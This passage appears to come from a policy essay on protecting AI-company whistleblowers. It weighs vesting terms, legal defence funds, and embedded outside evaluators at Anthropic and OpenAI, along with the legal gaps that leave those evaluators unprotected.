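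Gitau and colleagues go further and suggest accelerated vesting, in which the whistleblower receives the shares early. They compare this to an SEC award. It would encourage both honest and dishonest reports more strongly than continued vesting, since a successful claimant could get her stock sooner than if she had stayed silent. Continued vesting is easier to defend because it gives her only what she would have received by keeping her job, but it leaves her with an interest in the share price.

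The easiest reform for a company is to publish its exit terms. It could publish only the standard forms and leave out what it pays anyone, though it may still object that rivals would study its terms or that individual settlements are private. Employees would lose just as much by speaking, but they could find out what they stood to lose before taking the job.

Legal funds help employees pay for legal disputes with their employers. When Ruth considered refusing OpenAI's exit papers, the expected cost was $99,000. A fund that covered her $150,000 in legal fees would have reduced that to $54,000. It would also have let her start a case when her only wealth was stock she could not sell. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers defence grants and helps insiders find lawyers, often free of charge. Its Third Opinion service lets them ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential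 information.

A company could pay a fixed yearly sum to an independent legal fund for its staff. It would be unlikely to want to finance lawsuits against itself directly, and staff might not trust a fund that it controlled. Companies could reasonably object if the fund backed weak cases to attract publicity, so the fund's lawyers would have to turn some people away.

### Evaluators inside the companies

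Evaluators from outside the company can look for the same dangers that staff do, without owning its shares. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company, and that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this.

Anthropic gave the details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes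 independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

If one of METR's six people discovers a failed safety test at Anthropic, she has no Anthropic equity grant to forfeit or lock-up to wait out, and Anthropic cannot dismiss her. Her report could also reach the public, while even a successful whistleblower complaint under SB 53 might never become public. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues on these grounds that outside organisations, which do not have employees' conflicting incentives, are best placed to oversee models.

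Evaluators still have other reasons to avoid criticizing the company. It decides whether to invite them back, and those who hope to work at an AI company one day may not want to anger it. METR's team of six is also small, with one person for about every 880 Anthropic employees, and a problem can arise in a meeting that none of them attends. At OpenAI, the agreed scope could leave out a whole subject.

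Outside evaluators do not have the same legal protection as staff. SB 53 leaves them out, and the federal bill would cover a company's own employees and contractors but not the staff of an independent group that tests its models under a partnership. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

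Governments have begun to formalize outside scrutiny of AI companies. In September, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. The same month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using external auditors.

Evaluators will still depend on staff to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak after objecting to how he had communicated with METR, so an engineer there might now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions frankly. A company could remove that doubt by stating in its NDAs that staff may tell embedded evaluators anything relevant to safety. The usual objection about trade secrets is weaker here, since the company has already given the evaluators access and can remove confidential details before they publish. Ruth could then report the failed test without breaking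 her contract, and the evaluators could check it. To protect her $6 million of unvested stock, the company would also have to promise not to punish her for talking to them, and to keep her shares vesting if it broke that promise.
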